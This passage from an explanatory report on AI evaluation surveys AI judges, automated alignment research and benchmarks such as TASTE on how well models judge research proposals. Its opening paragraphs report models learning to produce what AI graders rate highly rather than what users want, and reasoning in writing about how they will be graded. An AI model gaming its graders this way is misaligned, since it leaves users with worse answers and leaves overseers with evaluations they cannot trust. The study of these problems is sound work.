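Developers can also replace the rater with an AI judge, which doesn't get tired and costs little to run for longer. But the formula for the miss rate applies to any judge. If an AI judge consistently overlooks some kind of error, training a model against that judge will favor that error.

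Limited evidence suggests that models have become good at pleasing AI judges. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", its term for a model reasoning in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. A model that does this isn't necessarily cheating and may still give an honest answer.

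AI does better when a test can show whether its work succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten problems in other models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks measured how well the methods worked. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also held up on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, which makes it less likely that they had merely learned to pass the test.

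### Judging research

Much research has no such test, and someone has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models can make that decision for AI safety research. They asked ten safety researchers to score proposals written by a model, then checked whether other models preferred the same proposals as the researchers.

The human scores were inconsistent. Each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. When two researchers scored the same pair of proposals, they agreed on the better one only 53 percent of the time, about as often as chance. They then discussed the proposals in pairs for another four minutes each and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 49 percent overall, but 68 percent where the original researcher felt strongly confident. The discussion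 seems to have made confidence a better guide to which judgments to trust without improving the average judgment. Nobody tested whether an hour alone with each proposal would have helped more.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, out of five. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the worst agreed about 41 percent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so most can't be distinguished from guessing.

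More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48 percent at its lowest effort setting and 60 percent at its highest, but it didn't consistently help the other models. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

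The gap between 60 and 77 percent means that a laboratory can't yet hand this kind of review to a model and expect it to make the choices the laboratory's experts would. The gap doesn't mean that people are reliable judges of research, because the benchmark consists of the clearest cases, and the researchers barely agreed with each other on ordinary pairs.

Models do much better at designing studies than at choosing what to study. In *TasteVal* (2026), which used measured results, the best model beat human experts at designing experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

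*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish. When experts reviewed a selection without knowing which were AI-written, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. This weakness is hard to catch in a six-minute review, because a reviewer can see how well a proposal is written long before working out whether it would succeed.
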